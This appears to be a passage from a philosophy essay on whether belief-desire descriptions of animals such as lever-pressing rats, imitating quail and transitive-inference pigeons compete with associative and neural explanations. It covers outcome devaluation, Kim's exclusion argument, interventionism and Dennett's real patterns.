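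The obvious intentional description is that the rat always knew that the lever meant salt, and only its desire for salt is new. That is correct but incomplete. It conflicts with the finding that thirsty rats don't work for sucrose until they have tasted it while thirsty, because if every desire required such a taste, the depleted rats should have ignored the lever. So the description has to limit that requirement to the learned preferences behind lever pressing, and allow that an appetite can directly change how strongly a cue attracts the rat. It also shouldn't say that the rat approaches the lever in order to get salt, since approaching never produced any.

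The experiment also narrows down the content of the rat's inner state. Before salt depletion, a state that meant "something bad is coming" and one that meant "salt is coming" would both have kept the rat away from the lever. After depletion, only a state about salt would give the rat a reason to approach. The state meets the requirements for agreement in content because the pairing of the lever with salt caused it, and its effect changed when the rat's need for salt changed.

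### When any mechanism matches any description

All these tests assume that we have a sensible way to translate between the descriptions. If we may translate however we like, agreement becomes worthless. Putnam gave a famous argument for this in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a simple machine alternates between states A and B once a minute for seven minutes, so that it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Putnam argued that a rock does the same:

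1. The rock's exact physical state is never the same at two different moments, because its surroundings always affect it slightly.
2. So we can give a separate name to the range of states that it passes through in each minute, from s₁ to s₇.
3. Let "A" mean being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let "B" mean being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. Under these definitions the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, and its physical state in each minute causes its state in the next.
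5. So the rock implements the machine, and a similar definition would make it implement any other machine of this sort.

Putnam's conclusion was more limited for systems with inputs and outputs, such as rats. Anything with the right inputs and outputs would have every set of inner states that could produce them, so saying that a rat has particular inner states would add nothing to a description of its behaviour.

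The rock satisfies the definitions only for the seven minutes that actually occurred. The definitions don't specify what the rock would have done if we had put it in state B at the start, so the rock meets no standard that involves interventions. David Chalmers made this objection in 1996. But he also showed that a rock with a clock and a dial could meet this stronger standard for any machine without inputs. He concluded that a machine's state must have several parts, each matching a separate part of the physical system.

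Beckers and Halpern found a similar problem with an earlier definition of causal abstraction. Suppose a dislike of sugar causes a rat to stop pressing in one model, while in another the dislike and the pressing are causally unrelated. If the only intervention we allow in the second model changes both at once, each model counts as a transformation of the other under that definition. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) adds that the fewer interventions we allow, the weaker the connection between the models.

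Beckers and Halpern fix this by deriving the translation of interventions from the translation of states. A change to the dislike alone must then translate into a change to the dislike alone, which rules out the false match. In stricter versions, every higher-level intervention must have a counterpart, and each higher-level variable must depend on a separate group of lower-level variables. The planning rat still passes, since its belief depends only on P and its desire only on U.

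Separate groups are less of a safeguard if we may first redefine the lower-level variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) contains a proof of this for neural networks. Researchers often test a network with an interchange intervention. They run it on one input, replace part of its inner state with the value that part would have had on another input, and see whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. This is like giving a healthy rat the stored worth of sugar from a sick one. Before the swap, they may convert the network's activity into a new set of variables, provided the conversion can be reversed.

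The theorem says that if this conversion can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- There are no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers.
- No layer of the network loses any information about the input.
- Some state of each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
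- The network gives the right answers for the task.

Roughly, the match is possible because each input produces a different inner state. The conversion can use the state to identify the input, then select whatever state leads to the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, in which a formula fits its data without capturing any real pattern.

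They also found such matches in practice. In their task, a language model is given a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and it has to supply the receiver's name. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a complicated enough conversion, interchange interventions matched the algorithm 100% of the time in networks whose connections were still random. Those networks had learned nothing, so the match can't have revealed a learned method for doing the task.

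The simplest restriction is to allow only linear conversions, which rotate or reflect the space of possible activity. These came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained network, and they did better roughly as the network improved at the task. But there is evidence that some networks store information non-linearly, which a linear conversion would miss. Another option is to weigh a conversion's accuracy against its complexity, although Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set the balance.

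We can also test the conversion on cases that played no part in choosing it. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find the conversion and different names to test it, the match largely disappeared. In animal research, a conversion chosen to fit the effects of illness should also work when we feed the rat until it is full or change its sodium level. The salt experiment is valuable because the new state let researchers test the rats' assigned beliefs and desires against behaviour that nobody had used to assign them.

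Requiring the translation to work on new cases still doesn't rule out the mechanical rat, which looks up its behaviour in a table of possible histories. Its place in the table always identifies its history, so we can translate each place into the belief and desire that a planning rat with that history would have stored. If we then move the mechanical rat to a place in the table whose history includes sugar making it ill, it will press less, as it should when it loses the desire. The translation generalises perfectly, but only because it calculates P and U from the history, which a planning rat does for itself. To deny that the mechanical rat has beliefs and desires, we have to object that this calculation happens in the translation and not in the rat.

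## Whether the descriptions compete as explanations

One psychologist says that a rat presses a lever because it wants sugar, and another says that it presses out of habit. These hypotheses compete, and an experiment might show that one is wrong. But suppose both psychologists accept that the rat plans, and that a state of its brain matches a desire for sugar under every experimental change they can make. They could still disagree about whether the desire or the neurons caused the press, and further experiments on lever pressing are unlikely to settle that.

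### Morgan's canon

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), C. Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule that we should not interpret an animal's action as the result of a higher mental faculty if we can interpret it as the result of one lower on the psychological scale. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog push its head between the railings in various places until it happened to lift the latch, and only gradually come to do so straight away. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

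Psychologists call this rule Morgan's canon and usually defend it by appeal to simplicity. Nearly all animals can form associations, so explaining behaviour by association requires no new capacity, whereas explaining it by reasoning requires one that the animal may not have. But a hypothesis that assumes only simple capacities can still be complicated, because it may need a long list of separate associations where one belief and one desire would be enough. Morgan admitted that it often seems simpler to say that an animal reasons, but replied that an explanation's simplicity doesn't make it true.

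In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett holds that we should attribute beliefs to something only if no simpler description covers the same cases. He applies this condition to a thermostat that closes its switch at 66 degrees and opens it at 70. One physical rule covers everything this thermostat does, so Bennett rejects as false the claim that it wants the room to be at 68. On his view, the claim would be false even if nobody had found the rule. His condition is weaker than Morgan's canon, because he would keep the belief and the desire if the lower-level description needed a thousand separate mechanisms.

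### Quail that copy a rewarded neighbour

Morgan's canon, as psychologists now apply it, assumes that we can tell an associative explanation from a rational one. In *Rational or associative?*, Papineau and Heyes doubt that we can. (Heyes also proposed the tests for belief and desire with Dickinson.) Their main example is an experiment on imitation.

Akins and Zentall (1998), in *Imitation in Japanese quail*, let 32 male quail each watch another bird from the next chamber. Most of the watched birds worked a treadle, a small metal plate near the floor, by either pecking it or stepping on it. Some got food after every response, while others got none. A control group watched a bird that ate from time to time but never worked the treadle. Each observer watched for five minutes and then had ten minutes with the treadle.

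A moving plate might attract an observer's attention, but it would do so whether the demonstrator used its beak or its foot. Attention alone therefore can't explain why an observer would copy one action and not the other. Akins and Zentall left out five birds that made no more than four responses. The other 27 gave these results:

| What the observer saw | Number of observers | Average share of responses that were pecks |
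|---|---|---|
| Pecking, with food | 5 | 84% |
| Stepping, with food | 6 | 16% |
| Pecking, without food | 5 | 59% |
| Stepping, without food | 5 | 46% |
| Eating only | 6 | 30% |

The difference between 84% and 16% was statistically significant, but the difference between 59% and 46% was not. However, the groups were very small, and the evidence that food changed how much the birds copied is an interaction with an F value of 4.85, only slightly above the roughly 4.45 needed for significance.

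A natural explanation is that the observers wanted food and believed that copying would get it. Standard associative learning doesn't obviously explain the result. An observer neither pecked nor ate while it watched, so instrumental conditioning had no rewarded response to strengthen. Classical conditioning could link the sight of pecking with the sight of food, but that might only make the observer approach a pecking bird. An automatic tendency to mimic should produce copying whether or not the demonstrator gets food.

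Papineau and Heyes show that a stimulus-response theory can explain the result after all. Quail are highly social, so an observer has probably often eaten alongside other birds, and the sight of another bird eating may have become rewarding in itself. If the observer also has a slight tendency to mimic, seeing the demonstrator eat would reinforce it.

Papineau and Heyes suggest using outcome devaluation to distinguish this explanation from the rational one. Pecking would earn the demonstrators red food, and stepping would earn them a food that looks different but is equally tasty. The observers would eat their fill of one food before the test. An observer that believes pecking brings the red food should peck less after a large meal of it, but the meal should make no difference to an observer that has learned only an urge to peck when it sees the treadle. Nobody had run this experiment when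 they wrote.

Papineau and Heyes argue that even if the quail did peck less, we couldn't conclude that they had reasoned. The birds might have associated pecking with red food, and a lack of appetite for red food might then inhibit pecking. Dickinson described a mechanism of this sort in 1994. It is still associative, but it links a response to its outcome.

Papineau and Heyes ask what "rational" could mean if it excludes an association of this kind. The use of representations doesn't seem to distinguish reasoning from association. An animal that has learned that a response brings food in certain conditions carries that information, and the biological purpose of such learning is to produce the information when it is true. When the animal perceives those conditions and has a drive for food, the information and the drive together lead it to respond, much as a belief and a desire would.

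Any real mechanism limits which inferences an animal can draw from what it knows. Association certainly does. An observer quail could learn by classical conditioning that another bird's pecking comes before food, yet be unable to use this when choosing whether to peck. But if reasoning is distinguished from association by being able to draw any inference, that standard won't help to explain how a real mechanism works.

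Papineau and Heyes prefer to ask which inferences a mechanism permits. Suppose a rat presses a lever for food whenever a light is on, and then learns that a tone goes with the light. If it now presses when it hears the tone, it has combined two pieces of information. We can describe how it did so without deciding whether to call the process reasoning.

### Transitive inference

Allen is also unsure that the contrast holds in general, but thinks it can be clear in a particular case. Allen's *Transitive inference in animals* discusses animals that seem to work out that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In the standard experiment, an animal learns about five arbitrary items, two at a time, by getting food when it chooses A over B, B over C, C over D, or D over E. It then has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together. Rats, pigeons and monkeys reliably choose B.

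With only three items, the test would be A against C, and the animal could choose the one that had always brought a reward. With five, the test is B against D, and each of these has brought a reward half the time. Dusek and Eichenbaum, who used the task with rats in 1997, called choosing B "unambiguous evidence for transitive inference".

But an associative explanation already existed. B has appeared next to A, which is always rewarded, and some of A's value may have transferred to it. D has appeared next to C, which is rewarded only half the time. Zentall and Sherburne tested this idea by training pigeons on two unconnected pairs. Choosing A over B was always rewarded, choosing C over D was rewarded half the time, and choosing B or D was never rewarded. This training did not rank B above D, but the pigeons still tended to choose B over D.

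Allen suggests a test with seven items, A to G, in which the animal has to choose between C and E. Their neighbours have been rewarded equally often, so C can have the higher value only if value has passed from A to B and then to C. If each item gains a tenth of the value of the better item beside it, then with five items B ends up at 0.6 and D at 0.556, a difference of 0.044. With seven, C ends up at 0.56 and E at 0.5556, a difference of 0.0044. Transfer would therefore have more difficulty explaining a reliable preference for C than a preference for B over D in the five-item series. Training is slow, however. Five birds from each of two species of jay took hundreds of trials to learn a seven-item series.

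Allen's cognitive hypothesis is that the animal stores the whole order and uses it to compare any two items. The associative hypothesis is that the animal stores only how strongly each item attracts a response. An engineer would build these two systems differently, even if neither could draw unlimited inferences.

Dusek and Eichenbaum's results suggest that a rat may have both an associative mechanism and a stored order. Rats with damage to the hippocampus could still learn to choose correctly within the training pairs but did worse on some new pairs, including B and D. This doesn't prove that healthy rats store an order, because the damage might have disrupted the transfer of value instead. But it gives us a reason to look for two mechanisms, and Allen sees no reason to prefer an associative model by default just because it fits the choices.

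He also doubts that we can learn much about animals in the wild from the five-item task. A troop of 80 baboons contains 3,160 pairs, and monkeys learn their place in such a hierarchy quickly, whereas pigeons may take months to learn four pairs.

### What devaluation and omission can separate

A defender of the contrast between association and reason can point out that experiments already distinguish between some of the hypotheses. Devaluation showed that Adams and Dickinson's briefly trained rats had stored more than a link from lever to press, and the omission test gave evidence against the hypothesis that the pigeon believes pecking brings food.

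But a response-outcome association can pass tests like these. It passes the devaluation test if the food's current value affects whether the rat responds, and the free-pellet test if the association weakens when food becomes just as likely without a press. So a psychologist who calls the rat's pressing associative and one who calls it rational may be describing the same thing.

There may still be a difference in what the rat has stored. "Pressing causes pellets" has a direction, while a bare association only links the two, so the thought of a pellet might equally prompt a press. If this difference affects the rat's behaviour, or what we would find inside it, we can test for it. The hypothesis that the tests support will then be more precise than either "rational" or "associative".

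The planning rat stores two numbers, which we can call either a response-outcome association and an incentive value or a belief and a desire. Papineau and Heyes are right that the experiments don't favour either pair of names.

The descriptions do compete as explanations of the habitual rat's behaviour. If a cached value or a bare habit makes it press the lever, then it doesn't press because it now wants sugar, and a devaluation experiment can show this. Morgan's canon isn't much use for either rat, because an experiment can decide between the hypotheses about the habitual rat, and it is unclear that there are two hypotheses about the planning rat.

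### The exclusion argument

Even if everyone agrees that a rat plans, its desire may still have a rival in its own brain. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument concerns minds and brains in general, and List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, set out a simplified version. Applied to the planning rat, it runs:

1. The rat's desire for sugar supervenes on the state of its brain but isn't identical to it, since a different brain state could underlie the same desire.
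2. The press is a physical event, and any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Here that is the state of the rat's brain, given a lever within reach and working muscles.
3. If one thing is sufficient to cause an event, nothing distinct that supervenes on it causes that event too.
4. So the rat's desire doesn't cause the press.

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, illustrates the intuition behind the third premise with a boy in Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*. At dawn the boy points and shouts orders, believing he is making the courthouse clock strike and the sun rise. But the clock's wheels and clapper would have made it strike anyway, so his orders contribute nothing. If the brain state guarantees the press, the rat's desire seems to contribute nothing either.

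*Determinables, Determinates, and Causal Relevance* (2020) explains that Kim's argument allows two ways to save mental causes. One is to say that the rat's press has two full causes, just as a prisoner may die from two soldiers' bullets, each fatal by itself. But either soldier could have fired without the other, whereas the rat can't have a desire without some underlying brain state. The other way is to deny the first premise and reduce the desire to something physical.

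The argument applies to more than desires. The value a planning rat assigns to sugar and the value a habitual rat has cached also supervene on the rats' neurons. If different neurons could store the same number, the third premise rules these values out as causes too. The past rewards and illnesses in a behaviourist description don't compete with the present brain state as causes in this way, because they happened earlier and helped to produce it.

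Bennett allows that a chemical explanation of any single action may be deeper and more exact than one that cites beliefs and desires. But belief-desire explanations group together actions that chemistry wouldn't, which is a good reason to keep using them. Bennett deliberately avoids the question of whether these explanations are causal.

### The pigeon that pecks at red

Yablo's best-known reply, from 1992, involves a pigeon. In the version in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), the pigeon, Sophie, has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, and its redness supervenes on its being scarlet, so by the third premise its redness didn't cause the peck. But Sophie would have pecked at any shade of red, so redness looks like the better candidate for the cause.

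Yablo explains this by requiring a cause to be proportional to its effect, which means it should be enough for the effect without including anything the effect didn't need. He makes this precise by saying that x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red without being scarlet, so red screens off scarlet.

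Yablo also thinks that red is in a sense part of scarlet, much as drinking is part of guzzling. His rule is that a cause must screen off anything it is part of, and none of its own parts may screen it off. He takes mental states to be parts of brain states in this sense, so he doesn't think they compete as the boy and the clockwork do.

The planning rat's desire for sugar passes Yablo's test. The rat would still have pressed if a slightly different pattern of firing had given it the same desire, so the desire screens off the exact pattern. In the habitual rat, a cached value plays this role instead. It would have led to pressing whichever neurons stored it, and the rat keeps pressing after illness has removed its desire for sugar. On Yablo's account, therefore, pressing has a higher-level cause in both rats, but that cause is a present desire only in the planning rat.

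One objection is that the mind isn't related to the brain as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) points out that shades of the same colour must exclude one another, and argues that brain states don't meet this condition. A target can't be both scarlet and crimson all over, but a brain might store the value of sugar in two places at once, either of which would be enough for the agent to want it.

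Proportionality may also be too strict. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that some mental causes aren't proportional to their effects. Suppose someone with a raging thirst drinks a glass of water, when a mild thirst would have been enough. On Yablo's rule, the raging thirst isn't the cause. It is odd to deny that the raging thirst made the person drink, though Yablo could reply that the thirst caused the drinking and its strength was irrelevant. Proportionality may be a guide to which cause is most useful to mention rather than a condition for being a cause, and if so, it can't be used to show that Kim is wrong. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* likewise concludes that proportionality can't rescue mental causes from exclusion.

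### Dretske on what learning explains

Even if the rat's desire causes the press, it may not matter that the desire is for sugar. What a state is about depends partly on things outside the animal, such as which food it has met in the past. In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske as saying that we can change these external facts without changing the animal's causal powers. Dretske compared the problem to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass, where any meaning her words have plays no part in breaking it.

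In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske offered a solution that distinguishes what sets off a movement from why an inner state produces that movement and not another. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the finger sets off the ringing, but the electrician's work explains why the button rings a bell and doesn't open the garage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* lists this general approach, on which mental and physical causes explain different things, among the replies to the exclusion problem.

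In an animal, learning makes the connections that an electrician makes in a device. During training, the sight of the lever puts the rat into an inner state that indicates a lever. Pressing in that state brings sugar, so learning connects the state to pressing. The state comes to control the movement because of what it indicates, and for Dretske this is how its content helps to explain the behaviour. The rat's desire also helps to explain the behaviour, because it makes sugar a reward.

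Beliefs and desires explain the habitual rat's behaviour surprisingly well. When the rat sees the lever, it presses because pressing used to earn sugar, at a time when it wanted sugar. But this explanation relies on a past desire, and the rat still presses even if illness has since removed that desire.

The planning rat is harder for Dretske to explain. Learning explains how the rat came to store a link between pressing and sugar. But after sugar makes it ill, the rat presses less without any new experience of pressing, because it combines the stored link with the lower value it now gives sugar. The ability to combine them is presumably innate, at least in part.

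According to Papineau and Heyes, Dretske holds that the content of an animal's states doesn't guide its behaviour when the structures that produce the behaviour are hard-wired. They object that a structure built by natural selection should be no less rational than the same structure built by learning. The rats that approached a salt lever as soon as they needed salt are another difficulty for Dretske's view. They had kept away from that lever throughout training, so learning can't have connected its appearance to approach.

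Kim's question about the moment of the press also remains. An exact copy of a trained rat would press just as the original does, although it had never learned anything. Dretske could accept this, because he wanted to explain how the original's brain came to work as it does, not what moves its paw now. His account gives a trained rat a desire that helped to shape its pressing, but it doesn't show that the content of that desire has any effect when the rat presses.

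### Making a difference

James Woodward's interventionist theory starts from the way experimenters test for causes. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he counts one variable as a cause of another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Under List and Menzies's stricter condition, a cause makes a difference to an effect if, in all relevantly similar situations, the effect occurs when the cause is present and doesn't occur when it is absent.

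They give the example of a drug that cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking exactly 150 mg didn't, because 200 mg would also have worked, and neither did taking more than 50 mg, because 100 mg would have failed.

List and Menzies take another example from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, which recorded from neurons that encode where a monkey intends to reach. The team used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets the monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing have the same overall rate. List and Menzies argue that if a monkey hadn't had one particular sequence, it would have had another that encoded the same intention, and would have reached anyway. They conclude that the intention made a difference to the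 reach but the exact sequence didn't.

This reverses Kim's argument, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. List and Menzies show that this exclusion doesn't always happen. If Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet, then scarlet rather than red would make the difference. If any small change in how the brain realised an intention would have prevented the action, the intention and the brain state could both make a difference. Whether one cause excludes another therefore depends on the particular system.

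Their condition assumes that causes determine their effects, so for the planning rat we can treat pressing more than half the time as the effect. The rat does this when it wants sugar and not otherwise, so the desire makes a difference. The exact pattern of firing makes no difference, as long as another pattern would have given the rat the same desire.

Which description best explains the rat's behaviour would depend on what is being explained. If sugar's value to the rat fell from 1 to 0.9, its chance of pressing would fall only from 82% to 79%. The rat's desire for sugar could explain why it still presses more than half the time, but explaining the exact figure would take more than that desire. Explaining the exact path of its paw would take a great deal of neural detail.

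The habitual rat presses 82% of the time whether or not it wants sugar, but changing its cached value would change how often it presses. This matches the result of outcome devaluation, as expected, because devaluation is close to an intervention on desire. The rat's past desire did make a difference, since pressing for a food it disliked wouldn't have produced a high cached value. We can therefore explain its pressing by its past desire for sugar, but not by its present one.

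List and Menzies's claim that the neural pattern isn't a cause depends on how we imagine its absence. If an experimenter silenced the neurons that store the worth of sugar, the planning rat would lose its desire and press less, so the pattern would also count as making a difference. List and Menzies accept that context affects which situations count as relevantly similar. *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* traces some of the disagreement between Woodward and Menzies to these assumptions about what would have happened. The desire makes a difference whichever way we imagine the pattern's absence, so it counts as a cause whether or not it excludes the neurons as a cause.

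Kim would object that this isn't the kind of causation he meant. He thinks a cause must produce its effect, and that it isn't enough for the effect to depend on the cause. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means reliably guaranteeing an effect, then a man's contraceptive pills would count as producing his failure to get pregnant. This gives Kim a reason to say more about production, but it doesn't prove that no better account is possible.

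In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner recalls an objection he raised in 2010 from within interventionism. A proper intervention on a rat's desire should affect its press only through that desire. But nobody can change the desire without also changing the rat's brain, which affects the press as well. If we hold the brain fixed to remove this second influence, the desire can't change at all.

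In response, philosophers have revised the definition so that experimenters needn't hold fixed what the cause supervenes on. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, likewise holds that a property can be a cause even if it supervenes on a distinct property. The revision is sensible because nobody could separate a desire from its brain state the way we can remove caffeine from the pills in a drug trial. Under the revised definition, the planning rat's desire causes its pressing, but the habitual rat's desire doesn't.

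A drawback of this view is that no experiment can show that the desire contributes anything beyond what the brain state contributes. Someone who demands such a contribution is treating the desire and the brain state as separate causes, but the first premise of the exclusion argument is only that they aren't identical.

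## Four accounts of how the descriptions are related

Whether a rat's desire and its neurons can be rival causes of its behaviour depends on what a desire is. Philosophers have given four main accounts of how beliefs and desires relate to an animal's mechanism and behaviour. Most of their examples involve people, but each account has consequences for the planning rat and the habitual rat.

### Reduction: beliefs and desires are inner states

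David Lewis held that a belief is whatever inner state has the causes and effects that we expect of that belief. Applied to the rat, the argument he published in 1966 is:

1. By definition, the belief that pressing brings sugar is the state that typically results from getting sugar by pressing, and that makes a rat press if it also wants sugar.
2. Some physical state of the trained rat's brain has these causes and effects.
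3. So that physical state is the rat's belief that pressing brings sugar.

The definition mentions wanting, which looks like the circularity Chisholm found in behaviourist translations. Lewis avoided it by defining all the mental terms together. He imagined a detective describing how three people, X, Y and Z, committed a murder, including what each did and how they dealt with one another. The story defines three roles at once, and later evidence shows who filled them. Similarly, our ordinary talk of beliefs and desires defines a set of connected roles, and neuroscientists can discover which states fill them.

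Kim turned this into a procedure, which Bosse and colleagues follow in their work on the sea slug. A scientist defines a mental state by its causal task, finds the physical states that perform the task, and then explains how they do it. For a desire for sugar, the task includes weakening when sugar makes the rat ill and then reducing any action that used to earn sugar. The planning system's stored worth of a pellet does exactly this, so the remaining job is to find where and how the brain stores it. (This is the reply to the exclusion argument that denies its first premise.)

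Jerry Fodor agreed that beliefs are inner states with causal roles, and added that they have the form of sentences in a "language of thought". The rat's belief would then have one part that stands for pressing and another that stands for sugar. But Fodor didn't think the laws of psychology reduce to those of physics, because he accepted multiple realisability.

Multiple realisability is also the main objection to Lewis. If an octopus can want food too, wanting food can't be the same thing as the rat's brain state. Lewis replied that "the winning number" is a particular number in each lottery, but it can be 12 in one and 31 in another. In the same way, wanting food could be one physical state in rats and another in octopuses.

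Boogerd, Bruggeman and colleagues (2002), in *Inter-level relations in computer science, biology, and psychology*, build a similar idea into the laws that connect two levels. In Ernest Nagel's classic account of reduction, scientists deduce the higher-level theory from the lower-level one, using definitions that hold everywhere. Boogerd and colleagues, who include Jan Treur, prefer a "context-specific reduction relation". For an animal, the context would be its makeup, and the law would have this form:

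If an animal has makeup C, it believes that pressing brings sugar if and only if it is in state S.

An animal with a different makeup would need a different S. The idea comes from computing, where the same line of a program can correspond to different machine instructions on different computers. For any one computer, we can state the correspondence exactly and have software check that it preserves the program's meaning. Boogerd and colleagues think this is more useful than supervenience, which doesn't specify the exact correspondence. They also warn that the analogy between programs and psychology needs more study.

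It is hard to decide how broadly to define a makeup. If C covers all healthy rats, the law may be false, because two healthy rats could store the same information differently. Narrowing C to one rat on one day may make the law true, but then it can't be used to predict what other rats do. Brain damage in the same places affects most rats' lever pressing in similar ways, which suggests that a useful C exists for rats, though it would probably describe brain systems rather than single cells.

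Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett objected in 2003 that a pattern of neurons, unlike a belief, can't be right or wrong about anything. Kim's view suggests an answer. The belief is the inner state, and its content is our way of specifying that state by its relations to things outside the animal. A stored probability of 0.5 is then wrong in the extinction test because it relates to a lever that no longer works.

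On this account, the planning rat literally has a belief and a desire. In the habitual rat, the cached value fills neither role, since it doesn't fall when the rat comes to dislike sugar. The habitual rat may still have a belief about the lever, though, since overtrained rats seem to keep a record of what pressing the lever produced. A reductionist can say that the habitual rat has kept the belief and lost the desire, and that neither now controls its pressing.

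Finding the state that fills a role doesn't oblige anyone to stop talking about beliefs. Bosse and colleagues distinguish whether a reduction exists from how scientists use it. Programmers have reason to trust a programming language and keep using it because they know that software will translate every instruction into machine code.

### Elimination: beliefs as a false theory or a loose summary

Paul Churchland expects that neuroscientists will find nothing in the brain that matches our talk of beliefs and desires. His argument of 1981 has four steps:

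1. Our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory about what causes behaviour.
2. The theory explains little about sleep, learning or mental illness, has hardly improved in over two thousand years, and fits poorly with the rest of science.
3. When a theory fails this badly, we should conclude that the things it describes don't exist. Chemists did so with phlogiston, a substance that burning objects supposedly gave off.
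4. So there are probably no beliefs or desires.

Churchland accepts that the theory is useful, and *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) quotes him praising how well it helps us understand complicated agents. But he thinks a sentence captures only a small part of what is going on in the speaker's brain, much as a shadow captures only the outline of a solid object. A rat doesn't speak, so the sentence "pressing brings sugar" comes entirely from us.

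Stich also argued in 1983 that a mature science of the mind might have no use for beliefs. In 1990 he and two colleagues added that some artificial neural networks store everything they have learned in the same set of connections. If brains work like that, no separate part of the brain could be one particular belief.

By 1996 Stich had rejected the inference that if a theory is false, the things it describes don't exist. Ancient astronomers were badly wrong about what stars are, but stars exist. An eliminativist can reply that we can point at a star, whereas we know about beliefs, like phlogiston, only through the theory. That reply is weaker for the planning rat, because experimenters can change what the rat stores about the value of sugar without changing what it stores about the lever. Something in the rat therefore has at least two of the properties that the theory attributes to desires,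 since it can change separately from beliefs and it combines with them to affect behaviour.

A milder form of elimination treats beliefs and goals as a loose summary of behaviour. In 2011 the essayist Scott Alexander illustrated it with an imaginary robot that moves forward and scans its surroundings with a camera. Whenever the blue in part of the image passes a threshold, the robot fires a laser at that part of the scene. Anyone watching would probably say its goal is to get rid of blue objects.

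Two cases make that doubtful. When a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the hologram and ignores the projector, although only destroying the projector would remove the blue. When someone fits the robot with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it doesn't resist, and it then shoots at yellow things. Alexander concludes that the robot merely carries out its program. Nothing in the program looks like a goal, and an observer sees one only by generalising from a limited set of cases. Its builders may have had the goal of destroying blue objects, but the robot doesn't.

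One reply is that a system can have a goal without having a line of code for it. Similarly, a picture can have a red pixel even though no single bit in its compressed image file stands for that pixel. Dennett makes a similar claim that a system can follow rules of thought without storing them, just as birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics.

We can also write a goal into the program without changing what the robot does. Suppose a second robot represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, gives a lower score to a world with more blue cells, and predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. As long as it never revises that prediction, it will shoot at the same things as the first robot, including the hologram. So we can't tell how a robot will behave when shooting stops working just by checking whether its program contains a goal. The better reason to deny that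 the first robot has the goal of removing blue objects is that it keeps shooting in the same way when this no longer removes any blue, which we can observe without reading the program.

The habitual rat resembles the first robot. "It presses because it wants sugar" summarises its behaviour during training but does not fit its behaviour after the sugar is devalued, so an eliminativist is right to deny that desire.

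Elimination is harder to defend for the planning rat. The best argument for it is that "desire" covers states that work differently, such as those behind tray visits and lever presses in Balleine's rats. Scientists might eventually replace "desire" with two terms. That would revise the concept without showing that rats want nothing, just as the discovery that jade is two different minerals didn't show that jade doesn't exist.

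### Interpretation: beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Dennett thinks we needn't choose between finding beliefs in the head and denying that there are any. The intentional stance is a method of prediction, but he adds a claim about what it is to be a believer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list of the data.
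2. Describing an animal by its beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour from far less information than a complete physical description would need, though with some errors.
3. So this description captures a real pattern in the animal's behaviour.
4. Having beliefs and desires consists in showing this pattern.
5. So an animal that we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires.

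Dennett illustrates the first premise with printed frames of 900 dots. In each frame, a program printed ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to make five black bars, and added some random noise. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. If the frame has little noise, we can use far fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. In the noisiest frame, the bars have disappeared, and listing the exceptions takes as many bits as listing every dot.

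Information theory tells us how much we can save. If noise changes each dot with probability q, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits.

Identifying the wrong dots in a 900-dot frame takes about 73 bits with 1% noise and 730 with 25%. With 50% noise it takes 900, as many as listing every dot. Giving each frame a short name doesn't avoid this because, as Dennett points out, a system that could name every possible frame would need names up to 900 bits long.

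The same measure can show a belief-desire pattern in a rat's behaviour. Suppose a planning rat has 100 chances to press before the illness and 100 after, and presses on 82% of the first hundred and 18% of the second. (This ignores the gradual decline in pressing when no food arrives.) If we don't mention a change, we can say only that the rat presses half the time, and recording its choices takes about 200 bits. If we say that it usually presses when it wants sugar and usually doesn't otherwise, the record takes about 136 bits, plus a few to state the rule and when the desire changed. For a habitual rat that presses 82% of the time throughout, the record takes about 136 bits whether or not we mention what it wants.

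A behaviourist rule that rats press the lever less after illness would shorten the description just as much in this example, but it would need more clauses if the record also covered satiety, thirst and other foods.

Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell in a grid is either on or off, and has eight neighbours. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Some small groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement could work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. William Poundstone estimated that a self-copying arrangement containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells.

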